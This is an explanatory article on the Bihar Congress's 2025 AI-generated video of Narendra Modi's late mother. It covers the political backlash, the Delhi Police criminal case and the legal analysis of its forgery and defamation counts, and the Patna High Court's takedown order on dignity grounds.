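# The Bihar Congress's AI video of Narendra Modi's late mother (2025)

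## What did the video show, and why did it cause such anger?

On the evening of 10 September 2025, the Bihar unit of the Indian National Congress, India's main opposition party, posted a 36-second AI-generated video on X. In it, a man who looks like Prime Minister Narendra Modi dreams that his dead mother is scolding him for using her name to win votes. Bihar, a populous state in eastern India, was weeks away from electing a new assembly. Modi's party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), called the video an insult to his mother and to every mother in the country. Within a week, the Delhi Police had opened a criminal case and the Patna High Court had ordered the Congress to take the video down.

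### The clip

The Hindi caption means roughly "Ma has come in Sahab's dreams, watch the interesting dialogue". "Sahab" is a term of respect, close to "sir" or "boss". The clip names nobody, as Sharma (2025) noted in *'..Sapne Mein Aayi Maa'*, but "Sahab" was clearly Modi. The video is marked "AI GENERATED". Some newspapers dated the post to 11 September, but the copy embedded in Northeast Herald's *'Where is the disrespect?'* (2025) is dated 10 September.

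The man goes to bed saying he has finished the day's "vote chori" and can now sleep well. Vote chori, Hindi for "vote theft", was the Congress's slogan that year for its claim that elections were being rigged. His mother then appears. The Federal's *Bihar Congress to now probe viral AI video of Modi's deceased mother* gives the fullest version of her lines. She tells him that he made her stand in long queues during demonetisation, the government's sudden cancellation of high-value banknotes in 2016, and that he had reels (short social media videos) made of the washing of her feet. Now, she says, he is doing politics in her name in Bihar and having posters and banners printed about the insult to her. She accuses him of "nautanki" (theatrics) and asks how low he will fall for the sake of politics. He wakes with a start.

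Her first two complaints refer to real events, but the makers invented her resentment. Modi's mother queued to exchange old notes, and footage of her doing so was shown across the country. Modi also washed her feet on camera. (One English version of the dialogue mistakenly has her washing his feet; Lokmat Times' *NDA leaders slam Congress over AI video of PM Modi's mother* (2025) gives the line correctly.)

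Press reports name neither the video's maker nor the software used. Party sources told The Federal that the clip came from an "external agency" hired to produce social media content for the campaign. The agency was supposed to send each item to a WhatsApp group of senior leaders for approval. A member of the party's social media team said this video was sent to the group but was posted on X without anyone approving it, and that the same had happened with other videos over the summer. The party barred the agency from making anything new and set up a six-member team to find out whether the post was a mistake or mischief. All this comes from unnamed insiders with an obvious interest in blaming a contractor. The inquiry was also odd, because Rajesh Rathorre, who sat on it, and Pawan Khera, who oversaw it, had both just defended the video to reporters.

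Reports also conflict on when the party removed the clip. A party spokesman, Asit Nath Tiwari, said on 12 September that it was already gone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Bihar Congress orders probe into AI generated video mocking PM Modi*. That looks wrong, because The Federal reported after the 14th that the party had still not deleted it, and Scroll gave its view count on the morning of the 14th as seven million. Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (2025) puts the deletion after the court order of 17 September.

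The video's technique was unremarkable. Two weeks earlier, *Loudspeakers To Language Models* (Rizwan and Srivastava, 2025) had described how all of Bihar's main parties were making AI clips, often with free tools. A worker for one party said a one-minute video cost 2,000 to 3,000 rupees, about a third of what a shoot with local actors used to cost. In its most popular reel, the Congress's monkey mascot sang that the Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, was a vote thief. The monkey appeared beside caricatures of Modi and the election commissioner Gyanesh Kumar. The reel drew nearly four million views, and the comments ranged from laughter to digs at the Commission. Voters had therefore already seen an AI Modi accused of stealing votes, but the new video added his mother.

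### Darbhanga and Modi's reply

Heeraben Modi died in December 2022 at the age of 99, according to Deccan Herald. She had no political role, but her poverty and hard work are a large part of the story her son tells about himself.

The election, then expected in October or November 2025, set the National Democratic Alliance (NDA) against the opposition's Grand Alliance. The BJP leads the NDA, and its main partner in Bihar was the Janata Dal (United), or JD(U), the party of Chief Minister Nitish Kumar. In the Grand Alliance, the Congress was the junior partner of the Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), whose leading campaigner was Tejashwi Yadav. The Congress centred its campaign on the vote-theft charge, alleging that the Election Commission was helping the BJP to cheat. The Commission denied this. In August, Yadav and Rahul Gandhi, the Congress politician who leads the opposition in the lower house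 of parliament, toured the state on a "Voter Adhikar Yatra", or voter rights march, to publicise the allegation.

Late in the month, at a stop in Darbhanga, a man shouted abuse about Modi and his mother from the stage. Northeast Herald names him as Rizwi, alias Raja. The party's responsibility for the abuse is less clear. Sharma relayed reports that "Congress leaders" shouted it, while The Tribune's *Congress defends AI video of PM Modi's late mother amid BJP backlash* attributes it to a local supporter, which fits better with Northeast Herald naming one man. Yadav condemned the remarks.

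Modi answered on 2 September, when he launched a credit cooperative for rural women in Bihar by video link. The government expected around two million women to watch. According to the official summary, PMINDIA's *PM launches Bihar Rajya Jeevika Nidhi Saakh Sahkari Sangh Limited*, he said that the abuse insulted every mother, sister and daughter in the nation. He described his mother patching the roof before the monsoon, going to work when she was ill, and never buying herself a new sari. He said that people born into "royal dynasties" could not understand a poor mother's sacrifice or her son's pain. (Gandhi and Yadav are both the sons of famous politicians.) He urged the people of Bihar, especially its sons, to make sure that opposition leaders heard in every street that insults to mothers would not be tolerated. News Arena India also quotes him as saying that his mother "had nothing to do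 with politics".

The video is a reply to that speech. Modi had said that his mother stood outside politics, but he said it in a political speech to women voters a couple of months before an election. The clip's makers had her raise this objection herself and list earlier occasions when, in the Congress's view, her son had used her for show. Her line about posters and banners brings the list up to the row over Darbhanga. Sukhdev Bhagat, a Congress MP, said in Patna Press' *AI Video of PM Modi's Late Mother Sparks Row* (2025) that the message was that nobody should use Modi's late mother in elections.

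Bhagat then said that it was wrong to bring any mother into politics, which is hard to reconcile with a video that does so. Anand Dubey, a spokesman for the Shiv Sena (UBT), a Congress ally, was more consistent. In Lokmat Times' *'Frustration and moral decline'* (2025), he said that the Prime Minister had no right to ask for votes in his mother's name, and that neither the BJP nor the Congress should do this sort of thing.

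### The row

Most of the BJP's response came on 12 September. Shehzad Poonawalla, a national spokesman, wrote that the Congress had become "gaaliwadi instead of Gandhiwadi", devoted to abuse instead of to Gandhi. The former minister Ravi Shankar Prasad asked how anyone could stoop to making memes of a dead woman who had washed utensils to bring up her son. Neeraj Kumar of the JD(U) also objected to the timing, because the post went up during Pitru Paksha, when Hindus make offerings to their ancestors. The BJP's Arvind Kumar Singh said the video mocked the feelings of tens of millions of mothers.

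The earlier incident in Darbhanga explains much of the anger. In a post on X, the BJP said that the Congress and the RJD had first abused the Prime Minister's mother from a stage and had now made a video to insult her. Amit Malviya, who runs the party's social media operation, wrote, without offering evidence, that the abuse was happening on Rahul Gandhi's instructions.

Khera, the Congress's head of publicity, was the video's chief defender. He asked for a single word or gesture that showed disrespect to Heeraben. He said that parents have a duty to educate their children and she was only educating hers; if the child felt disrespected, that was the child's problem. He also said that Modi could not practise "touch me not" politics and had to accept even the opposition's sense of humour, but then said that the clip contained no humour, only "naseehat" (advice). Rathorre, the state party's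 media chief, told The Federal that every good mother scolds a worthless son. His defence is more candid, because the clip does insult Modi, and the Congress's case is that a serving prime minister has to put up with that.

Senior figures in the RJD, a Congress ally, worried that personal attacks on Modi were unpopular with voters, especially women, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BJP Slams Cong. For AI Video Of PM's Mom*. Congress insiders admitted to OHeraldo, in *NDA Hits Out at Congress for Circulating AI-Made Video of PM Modi*, that the timing was poor. Both groups had every reason to dismiss the outrage as staged, but they evidently thought some of it was real.

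### Taste, truth and likeness

The BJP and its allies were making several different complaints at once, and they are not equally good.

Most of what they said was about taste, including the words "shameful" and "disgusting", the point about Pitru Paksha and the appeals to the honour of mothers. Khera's challenge to find one disrespectful word does not really answer this complaint, because someone who thinks it indecent to make a political puppet of a man's dead mother will think so however dignified her lines are. This is a judgement about decency, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

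Some speakers said that the video was false. UNI's *Congress stands exposed after releasing AI generated video of PM Modi's mother* reports that Anamika Singh Patel, a BJP member of Bihar's upper house, called the words given to the mother an attempt to mislead people. The BJP MP Radha Mohan Das Agrawal called the clip misleading and accused the Congress of spreading falsehoods, as Sruti (2025) reported in *Congress Posts AI Generated Video Of PM Modi And His Mother*. The union minister Giriraj Singh called it "fraudulent". This is the weakest of the complaints, because viewers would be fooled only if they missed the label, missed that the scene is a dream, and did not know that Heeraben had been dead for nearly three years. A stronger version is that the video credits her with a grievance against her son that she is not known to have held. One line does make a factual charge. The man in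 bed says that he has finished the day's vote theft, and with this joke confession the Congress accuses Modi of rigging elections. The label doesn't affect whether that accusation is true, yet the accusation drew much less comment than the depiction of the mother.

The remaining complaint concerns the use of her likeness. Ashish Shelar, a BJP leader in Mumbai, objected to the Congress "using her image in their propaganda", and K.C. Tyagi of the JD(U) said that family members, especially dead ones, should be kept out of political fights. Nothing Khera said answers this objection. Even if the video deceived no one and contained no rude words, the party made a dead woman appear to campaign against her own son when she could neither agree nor reply. The Congress's best response is that Modi put her before the cameras first. That is a fair criticism of Modi, but she was alive when he washed her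 feet on film, and a son has some claim to his mother's memory that his opponents lack.

### Is it a deepfake?

The police case describes the video as a "deepfake", according to NDTV's *Case Filed Over AI-Generated Video By Congress On PM Modi, His Mother*. It is one in the broad sense of the word, which covers audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Both figures are recognisable, and the conversation never took place. The definition does not require the maker to hide anything, and scholars also use the word for material that a party releases under its own name. Sahoo (2026), for example, applies it to an official campaign video in *A Critical Political Economy of Campaign Deepfakes in Indian Elections*.

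Many people, though, take "deepfake" to mean a forgery meant to pass as a genuine recording. The dream clip hardly fits that description, but other videos from the same campaign fit it much better. A consultant told Rizwan and Srivastava that his firm was making AI videos of Modi addressing voters in local dialects and sending them straight to people's WhatsApp inboxes. The videos carried no watermark, and he conceded that voters often could not tell such material from real speeches. The term is correct for both, but it can make people suspect the dream clip of fraud, a suspicion warranted only for the dialect videos.

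### Timeline

- **Late August 2025:** A man abuses Modi and his mother from the stage at Darbhanga.
- **2 September 2025:** Modi replies in his address to women in Bihar.
- **10 September 2025:** The Bihar Congress posts the video.
- **12 September 2025:** BJP leaders condemn it, and the Bihar Congress announces an internal inquiry. Sanket Gupta, who heads the BJP's election cell in Delhi, complains to the police there.
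- **13 September 2025:** The Delhi Police register a First Information Report (FIR) against unnamed persons. An FIR is the document with which Indian police open a case and begin to investigate; it is not a charge.
- **17 September 2025:** The Patna High Court tells the Congress to remove the video. It does so on a public interest litigation (PIL), a petition that someone who has suffered no direct harm may bring on the public's behalf. The order is an interim one, meaning temporary and made before the court decides the case: a government lawyer said that the video was to stay withdrawn until the next hearing, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025).
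- **1 November 2026:** Jagran's *राहुल गांधी दिल्ली में कर रहे थे रैली* reports that Delhi Police officers have come to the Bihar Congress's headquarters in Patna, questioned people there and pasted up a notice. It demands information about the video and about who ran the party's X account.

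## Why did the Delhi Police open a criminal case, and where does it stand?

Sanket Gupta, convenor of the BJP's Delhi Election Cell, filed a complaint at the North Avenue police station in New Delhi on 12 September 2025. He accused the video's makers of damaging Modi's image and grossly violating the law, morality and the dignity of women, according to Rediff's *FIR over Cong's AI video on Modi and his mother* (2025), a story from the news agency PTI. The police registered an FIR the next day. Millennium Post's *AAP faces FIR* (2025) reports that the same station had opened a case in January against another opposition party, the AAP, over AI images of Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah.

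An FIR is weak evidence that anyone committed a crime. Indian police have to register one whenever a complaint, taken at face value, describes a "cognizable" offence, one they can investigate without a magistrate's order. In March 2025 the Supreme Court threw out a Gujarat case against the Congress MP Imran Pratapgarhi over a poem. It said that for speech offences that carry from three years to just under seven in prison, police should inquire whether there is a case at all before registering an FIR. The agency reports mention no such inquiry into Gupta's complaint, and the single day between the complaint and the FIR left little time for one.

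### Who is accused, and of what

Reports disagree about whom the police are pursuing. PTI, citing an official, said the case was against "unnamed persons". Khandelwal, in *FIR Against Congress Bihar Unit Over AI Deepfake Video of PM Modi*, adds that the police meant people linked to the clip's circulation through the Bihar unit's account. The news agency ANI referred to Congress "leaders" in *FIR against Congress leaders over deepfake of PM Modi's late mother* (2025). Nair (2025), in *Delhi Police Files Case Over AI-Generated Video By Congress On PM Modi*, reported that the main accused were the Congress party and its IT cell, which runs its social media. News Arena's *AI video of PM's late mother* (2025) and Jaano Junction's *Delhi Police Register Case Over AI Video Of PM Modi's Mother* reported the same, and NewsX's *Case Registered Against Congress, IT Cell, Over AI-Generated Mocking of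 PM Modi* (2025) gave a similar account.

Most of these reports say the case names the party and its IT cell, but they share much of their wording. Jaano Junction credits News18 and NewsX relies on India Today, so there may be only one or two original reports behind them. PTI's version is more likely to be right because it came from an official and appeared later the same evening, and because the police were still asking in November 2026 who had run the account. Gupta may well have named the party in his complaint, and the police may have opened the case without naming anyone.

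PTI lists sections 336, 340(2), 352, 356(2) and 61(2) of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), India's criminal code. ANI gives the first as 336(3) and 336(4) and adds "18(2)", which must be a mistake, since section 18 sets out the defence of accident and has no second subsection. It could be a misprint for 318(2), which punishes cheating.

Nair and NewsX also mention "insult to women", the Information Technology Act and the data protection law, none of which is on either agency's list. The data protection law is especially doubtful because the government had not yet brought it into force, and it provides for penalties imposed by a regulator, not for crimes.

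| BNS section | Offence | Longest prison term | May police investigate without a magistrate's order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336(3) | Forgery for the purpose of cheating | 7 years | Yes |
| 336(4) | Forgery to harm a reputation | 3 years | Yes |
| 340(2) | Using a forged record as genuine | Same as for the forgery | Yes |
| 352 | Intentional insult likely to provoke a breach of the peace | 2 years | No |
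| 356(2) | Defamation | 2 years | No |
| 61(2) | Criminal conspiracy | Depends on the crime planned | Depends on the crime planned |

When a complaint includes both cognizable and non-cognizable offences, the procedure code lets police treat the whole case as cognizable. The forgery sections therefore allowed police to investigate this one on their own authority. Without those sections, officers would have needed a magistrate's permission to investigate an insult, and defamation has stricter rules of its own.

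### Forgery

A video is an "electronic record" in Indian law, so someone can forge one just as they can forge a deed. Leaving aside tampering with an existing record, section 335 of the code covers someone who dishonestly or fraudulently creates a record so that others will believe another person made or authorised it. The deception must be about who made or authorised the record, so false content alone does not make it a forgery.

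The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2009 in *Mohammed Ibrahim v. State of Bihar*. A man had sold land that, according to the complainant, he did not own. The judges held that even if he did not own it, the sale deeds were not false documents, because he had signed as himself and had not pretended to be the complainant or to act on the complainant's behalf.

The Bihar Congress is in much the same position. It posted the clip on its own account, with a label saying that AI had made it. It was not trying to convince anyone that Modi had filmed himself going to bed or that his mother had left a recording.

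The words "dishonestly" and "fraudulently" are a further obstacle. In the code, "dishonestly" concerns gaining or losing property, and nobody did either here. "Fraudulently" requires an intent to defraud, which the Supreme Court took to mean deceit plus some injury to the person deceived in *Dr. Vimla v. Delhi Administration*, a judgment from the early 1960s. The clip did not deceive Modi, even if it injured him.

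Section 336(4) only sets a heavier penalty for something that is already a forgery. A prosecutor would probably rely on it, since the makers plainly wanted to damage Modi's standing, but a hostile motive can't turn an openly labelled video into a false record. The prosecutor might add that many viewers miss a small label or see copies without it. That argument could work with evidence that the makers were counting on viewers being misled this way, but a stranger who crops the label off is responsible for his own copy. An unlabelled clip passed off as a message from Modi himself would fit this offence far better.

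The allegation under Section 340(2) also fails because the party told viewers that the footage was artificial. That section applies to a person who fraudulently or dishonestly uses a record as genuine while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is forged.

### Insult and conspiracy

Section 352 fits a little better. The prosecution has to prove that someone provoked another person by insulting him on purpose, either intending him to break the peace or commit another crime, or knowing that he was likely to. The clip did insult Modi, but it is much harder to show that disorder was likely. In *Fiona Shrikhande v. State of Maharashtra* (2013), the Supreme Court said that the insult must be serious enough to provoke a person to break the peace, so ordinary rudeness does not qualify. The makers of the clip did not urge anyone to act, and the BJP leaders who took offence responded with statements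 and a police complaint. The prosecution's best argument is that the party posted the clip while people were still angry about Darbhanga.

Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to do something illegal, or something legal by illegal means. Several people presumably helped make the video, but agreeing to make a lawful video is not a crime, so this count depends on the others. It also might not apply to the party's leaders, because they would not have agreed to the post if the outside agency published the clip without approval, as party insiders told The Federal.

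### Defaming the dead and the living

Under section 356, defamation means publishing a claim about someone while intending to harm that person's reputation, or while knowing or having reason to believe that the claim will harm it. An explanation attached to the section extends this to a claim about a dead person if it "would harm the reputation of that person if living" and is "intended to be hurtful to the feelings of his family or other near relatives".

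The second condition is arguable. Modi had said publicly that the abuse of his mother pained him, and eight days later the party made her the speaker in an attack on him. A court could infer that the makers meant to hurt him, though they would answer that their aim was to take votes from him.

The case doesn't meet the first condition. The code counts harm to reputation only if it lowers a person in other people's eyes, for instance in moral or intellectual character. In the clip, Heeraben is an honest woman who scolds her son for exploiting her. Putting those words in her mouth may be indecent, but it doesn't make her look bad. Pawan Khera's question, "where is the disrespect?", is therefore quite a good answer to a charge of defaming her.

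Modi has a stronger claim, because his double's joke about vote theft accuses a serving prime minister of a grave crime. The party could say that nobody takes a dream sketch as a literal confession, but it was making the same accusation in earnest elsewhere. The code has exceptions for opinions given in good faith on a public servant's conduct, and for true statements published for the public good. To use the second, the Congress would have to prove that the vote theft happened. A defamation trial would therefore put the party's main campaign claim before a judge, which perhaps neither side wants.

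### Who may bring a defamation case

Gupta's complaint has a more basic problem on the defamation count. Under section 222 of the procedure code, a court may take up defamation only when "some person aggrieved" complains to the court itself. When the Supreme Court upheld criminal defamation in *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India* (2016), it said explicitly that nobody can file an FIR for it.

Judges have sometimes interpreted "aggrieved" broadly. Rahul Gandhi's 2023 conviction, which the Supreme Court later suspended, began with a complaint to a Surat court by Purnesh Modi, a BJP legislator. Gandhi had not mentioned him, but had made a remark about thieves named Modi. Gupta has no comparable link to Heeraben. Her children clearly could complain on her behalf, and the Prime Minister could also complain on his own behalf.

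The code has a special procedure for ministers defamed over their official conduct. A public prosecutor may complain to a higher court on their behalf, with the government's approval, but only within six months of the offence. For the original post, that period ended in March 2026.

The police can cite one precedent, *State of Orissa v. Sharat Chandra Sahu* (1996), in which the Supreme Court let police investigate bigamy because it was alleged together with a cognizable offence. Bigamy, like defamation, normally requires a complaint from the injured party. But the wife herself had complained in that case, and *Subramanian Swamy* is a later ruling specifically about defamation. Even on the reading most favourable to the police, the defamation count depends on a sound forgery count.

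### The visit to Patna

On 1 November 2026, more than thirteen months after the FIR, Delhi Police officers went to Sadaqat Ashram, the Bihar Congress's headquarters in Patna. Jagran reported that they questioned some people there and pasted up a notice to request information about the video and whoever operated the X account.

Rahul Gandhi was at Delhi's Ramlila Maidan that day, leading a rally that the Congress had planned as a show of strength against the Election Commission by the INDIA bloc, the national opposition alliance, according to webindia123's *Congress gears for mega Nov 1 INDIA bloc rally against EC* (2026). Rajesh Ram, the party's president in Bihar, said the police had deliberately chosen a day when all its leaders and workers from the state were in Delhi. He called the operation unlawful and accused the officers of threatening and mistreating the families of office staff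 who live in the compound. In his view, the rally had frightened Shah, and the government wanted to silence the protests against Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner.

Jagran gives no response from the police, so the allegation of threats rests on Ram, and if all the state's leaders really were in Delhi, he did not see what happened. Shah's ministry controls the Delhi Police, so a political order is conceivable, but Ram offered no evidence of one. The two sides were already quarrelling about Shah and the rally. The New Indian Express' *BJP challenges Rahul to prove Amit Shah is stopping people* (2026) reported that two days earlier the BJP had dismissed as a "lie" Gandhi's allegation that Shah was trying to keep people from reaching the rally.

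The visit was not unlawful just because the officers came from Delhi. Police investigating a cognizable offence may question anyone who seems to know the facts, but they can summon witnesses only from their own station's area or a neighbouring one, so Delhi officers have to travel to Patna to question staff there. The staff may refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them, and the power to question them does not allow officers to threaten their relatives.

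The timing is harder to defend. The officers wanted to know who ran an account, but they came when the people most likely to know were in another city, at a rally announced days before. They may have wanted to avoid a crowd of angry party workers, or they may not have thought about the timing. Either way, they were unlikely to learn much that day, and the visit was likely to annoy the Congress.

Their questions also suggest that the investigation had not got far. One of the first things investigators need to learn is who was behind the account. Who made the video matters even more, because the Supreme Court held in *Sheila Sebastian v. R. Jawaharaj* (2018) that only the person who made a false document can be guilty of forging it. If an agency made the video and someone else posted it, the police need evidence about both.

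Jagran mentions no arrest and no charge sheet, the document in which Indian police set out their evidence and ask a court to try named people. Without waiting for a charge sheet, the Congress can ask the Delhi High Court to quash the FIR on the ground that its allegations, even if true, do not amount to a crime. It would have a strong argument on the forgery allegation.

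## What did the Patna High Court order, and does its reasoning hold?

While the Delhi Police were opening their case, Vivekanand Singh, a lawyer in Patna, filed a public interest petition to have the video taken down. Panchbhai's *Patna HC Directs Facebook, X, YouTube to Take Down AI-Generated Video* gives the filing date as 15 September 2025, while *Patna HC Invokes Right to Privacy, Orders Removal of AI Video* gives it as the 16th. On the 17th, Acting Chief Justice P. B. Bajanthri and Justice Alok Kumar Sinha banned the clip until further orders. Their reasons, as legal reporters have summarised them, do not support the ban very well.

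### The petition

Singh's senior counsel, Santosh Kumar, called the clip "disgusting, disgraceful, distasteful and dishonouring", according to LiveLaw's *Patna High Court Directs Removal Of Bihar Congress's AI-Video* (2025). He said it attacked a dead woman's dignity during Pitru Paksha, while her son was performing rites for her. He also objected that the clip has her scold Modi over demonetisation, a policy the Supreme Court had upheld. This is a poor argument, because a lawful policy can still cause hardship, such as making old women stand in queues. Kumar added that Rahul Gandhi had known about the post, which is doubtful if, as party insiders claimed, nobody senior had approved it.

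The petition also asked the court to declare the video a "corrupt practice" under section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, India's main election statute, according to Supreme Today's *Patna High Court Orders Takedown of AI-Generated Modi Video* (2025). That section covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are likely to damage that candidate's chances. The publisher must be a candidate, an agent or someone acting with the consent of either, and must not believe the statement to be true.

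Modi was not standing for the Bihar assembly. Nobody else was a candidate yet either, because under the Act candidates are people who have been nominated, and the Election Commission did not announce the election until 6 October. The section requires a statement about the candidate whose chances it harms, so an attack on a party's leader does not qualify, even if, as Singh could argue, Modi was the face of the NDA's campaign and the attack hurt all its candidates. Singh also used the wrong procedure, because a candidate or voter has to raise a corrupt practice in an election petition after the result, usually to unseat the winner. The judges do not seem to have relied on the corrupt-practice claim.

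### Who had to do what

Most newspapers reported an order against the Congress. Rediff's *HC orders Cong to take down AI video of Modi* (2025), a PTI story, reported that the judges directed the party to remove the clip from its social media accounts, and The Statesman's *Patna HC terms Congress AI video on PM Modi a rights violation* gave a similar account. These reports seem to be based at least partly on what lawyers told reporters. The Tribune's *Patna High Court directs Congress to take off AI-generated video of PM* reported that the Election Commission's counsel told PTI the court had ordered "immediate withdrawal".

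The sentence that LiveLaw quotes from the order directs only Meta, Google India and X India "not to circulate the subject video clipping from here afterwards until further orders". SCC Online's *Patna High Court stalls circulation of AI generated video* (2025), a summary by a publisher of Indian law reports, describes a broader direction to "Respondents and others" to stop the clip circulating if it still was. The Bihar Congress was a respondent, so it probably had to take the post down too. Reports conflict on whether it had already done so.

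The court does not appear to have heard from the Congress. SCC Online lists lawyers for Singh, the Election Commission, the Union government and the state of Bihar, but none for the party, Gandhi or the platforms. Modi led the Union government, and his allies led Bihar's. The judges sent notices asking the absent parties to respond and set the next hearing for 15 October.

The judges also told Singh to give the court and every respondent a copy of the video on a pen drive, which suggests that the clip was not in the court file when they ruled. They may well have watched it elsewhere, as millions of other people had, but the people they restrained should have received the evidence before the ruling.

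### The judges' reasoning

SCC Online gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning, which starts from Article 21 of the Constitution. That article protects life and personal liberty, and Indian courts have long held that this includes a right to live with dignity. The judges said the right to life also includes reputation and a good name.

The court then said that any attempt to "stigmatize or marginalize an entire class of persons" violates Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law. It noted that Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions on freedom of speech, and that courts intervene when vulnerable groups suffer indignity. It concluded that, prima facie (on a first look), "humiliating a sizeable class of persons" by showing the clip was unacceptable in a constitutional democracy.

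The Statesman reported that the acting chief justice had called the video a violation of fundamental rights. One unclear sentence in SCC Online's summary could mean the same, but the summary also lists dignity, reputation and equality as points for further examination. The finding was therefore provisional, and Supreme Today overrates the ruling by calling it a "critical precedent".

Between them, LiveLaw and SCC Online name five earlier cases that the judges cited:

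| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Naz Foundation* (Delhi High Court, 2009) | Consensual gay sex between adults is not a crime. The Supreme Court reversed this in 2013 but came round to the same view in 2018. |
| *National Legal Services Authority*, or *NALSA* (Supreme Court, 2014) | Transgender people have a right to legal recognition of their gender. |
| *Subramanian Swamy* (Supreme Court, 2016) | Criminal defamation is constitutional, and reputation is part of the right to life. |
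| *K. S. Puttaswamy* (Supreme Court, 2017) | Privacy is a fundamental right. |
| *Ranveer Allahabadia* (Supreme Court, 2025) | A podcaster facing criminal cases over an obscene joke about parents could avoid arrest, on conditions that for a time kept him from airing shows. |

(LiveLaw's list includes a "NALSA Foundation" judgment, which looks like a blend of the first two.)

None of these cases is about a political sketch or a dead person's likeness. *Subramanian Swamy* helps the petitioner most, because defamation is one of the grounds on which Article 19(2) permits limits on speech. The others are national sovereignty, state security, foreign relations, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court and incitement to an offence. The list does not include dignity, and in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the list is complete and that judges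 cannot add to it by invoking other fundamental rights. The Patna judges therefore had to explain how the clip fell under one of the listed grounds, probably defamation or decency, but neither summary reports that they did.

*Kaushal Kishor* also helps the judges, because its majority held that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private parties as well as the state. Without that holding, it would be hard to use Article 21 against a political party or a social media company. But the ruling did not extend to Article 14, which is addressed to "the State". The Bihar Congress was in opposition, so it is difficult to see how its video could deny anyone equality before the law.

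### Which class of people?

The clip shows one man and his mother. Neither LiveLaw nor SCC Online reports which "sizeable class of persons" the judges thought it humiliated.

BJP leaders would say the video humiliated mothers, but the mother in it is the honest character, and nothing in it suggests that mothers in general are foolish or dishonest. The humiliated group could also be poor women, or Hindus who were honouring their dead that fortnight. Many of them may have found the clip offensive, but that is different from being humiliated by it. The Prime Minister's admirers are not in the position of the people in *Naz Foundation* and *NALSA*, whom the law itself had treated as criminals or refused to recognise.

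A defender of the order could find better support in *Amish Devgan v. Union of India* (2020), which neither summary mentions. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to quash criminal cases against a television anchor who had insulted a Sufi saint dead since the thirteenth century. An insult to one dead person can therefore affect a whole group of living people. But the saint's devotees are a religious community, and the court was concerned with hate speech that could set communities against each other. Nobody has suggested that the dream clip attacked a religion. In *Devgan*, the court also let police investigations continue, which is a smaller step than banning a video.

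The class finding is the judges' weakest, but it also best explains why they could hear Singh's case. Indian courts developed the PIL largely for people too poor or marginalised to sue for themselves, and the Prime Minister is neither. If the only people wronged were Modi and his mother, it is hard to see why a lawyer with no connection to the family should bring the case. A wrong to a large class of people would make it a matter of public interest.

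### Do the dead have a right to dignity?

Other High Courts have mostly refused to let families stop films about dead relatives.

In *Deepa Jayakumar v. A. L. Vijay* (2021), a niece of Jayalalithaa, the late chief minister of Tamil Nadu, asked the Madras High Court to block a film and a web series about her aunt. Two judges held that a person's privacy and reputation end at death and that heirs cannot inherit them. Because the series was already out, they said the niece could only sue for damages.

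In 2023 the Delhi High Court followed that ruling when the father of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput tried to stop a film based on his son's life and death. Justice C. Hari Shankar wrote that the son's rights had "died with the death of SSR", and that nobody may assert another person's right to privacy without authority. The Delhi ruling was interim and left the father's claim for damages open.

Seven weeks after the Patna order, a judge of the Madhya Pradesh High Court reached the same result in *Ms. Siddiqua Begum Khan Versus Union of India and Others* (2025). The case concerned a film that drew on the life of Shah Bano, a Muslim woman whose claim for maintenance from her former husband led to a famous Supreme Court judgment in 1985. Her daughter complained that the film-makers had invented dialogue. The judge replied that they were entitled to some leeway because the film carried a disclaimer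 and did not claim to be true. The Congress could make much the same argument, since its video was labelled and depicted a dream.

Other rulings go the other way. In 2018 a different Madras judge said that even the dead have a right to privacy (Kini, 2018, *Even Dead Persons Have Got A Right Of Privacy*). That case was also about Jayalalithaa, and the judge was refusing a DNA test to a woman who claimed to be her daughter. A Gujarat case about the saint Jalaram Bapa went further and let descendants block a portrayal in advance. The first judge to hear the Jayalalithaa film case declined to follow the Gujarat ruling, fearing that distant relatives would come forward to censor artists.

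The Patna judges were free to disagree with the Madras and Delhi High Courts, since one High Court's decisions do not bind another. But one of the judges in *Puttaswamy*, which the Patna judges themselves cited, wrote that privacy is "born with the human being and extinguishes with human being", and the Madras, Delhi and Madhya Pradesh cases all refer to that view. It was only one judge's opinion, but it counts against a petition on behalf of a dead woman.

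The right to dignity might survive death even if the right to privacy does not. In *Parmanand Katara v. Union of India* (1995), the Supreme Court said that Article 21 requires dignified treatment of a person's body after death. However, that case was about hanged prisoners, and requiring decent treatment of a corpse is very different from controlling what people may say about the dead.

Some legal commentators think technology has weakened the older rulings. IPRMENTLAW, a site on media and entertainment law, has questioned whether *Deepa Jayakumar* makes sense "in the age of technology". Supreme Today's *Patna High Court Threatens Meta with Contempt* suggests that dignity could give relatives a broader basis for complaint than defamation law.

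They have a point, because viewers know that an actress playing Jayalalithaa is an actress, and the Shah Bano film gave its heroine a different name. The Bihar Congress used AI to make a recognisable Heeraben say things she never said. A law against using the dead in this way without their family's consent would be reasonable, perhaps with an exception for satire. But the Patna judges did not set out such a rule, and a legislature could define its limits better than two judges could in a day.

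Modi's own position is stronger because he is alive. In the Madras and Delhi film cases, the relatives were mainly asserting the dead person's rights. Those cases do not rule out a son's claim that a fake of his mother violates his own dignity. But Modi did not bring this petition, and he would have to overcome the wide latitude that courts usually give to criticism of people in office. The Madras judges quoted an earlier Bombay ruling that those in important positions need shoulders "broad enough" to accept criticism gracefully. The Gujarat High Court was less tolerant in a 2023 case reported by SCC Online, refusing bail to a man over abusive posts about Modi and his late mother.

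### A ban before a hearing

Even a good claim would not by itself justify an immediate ban. In *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside an order that had forced a news organisation to take down an article before the organisation could defend it. The judges warned that such orders can suppress material before anyone has tested the complaint, and said courts should grant them only in exceptional cases, for instance where the material is plainly false or malicious. That case was a company's defamation suit, but the warning applies at least as strongly to an opposition party's attack on a prime minister.

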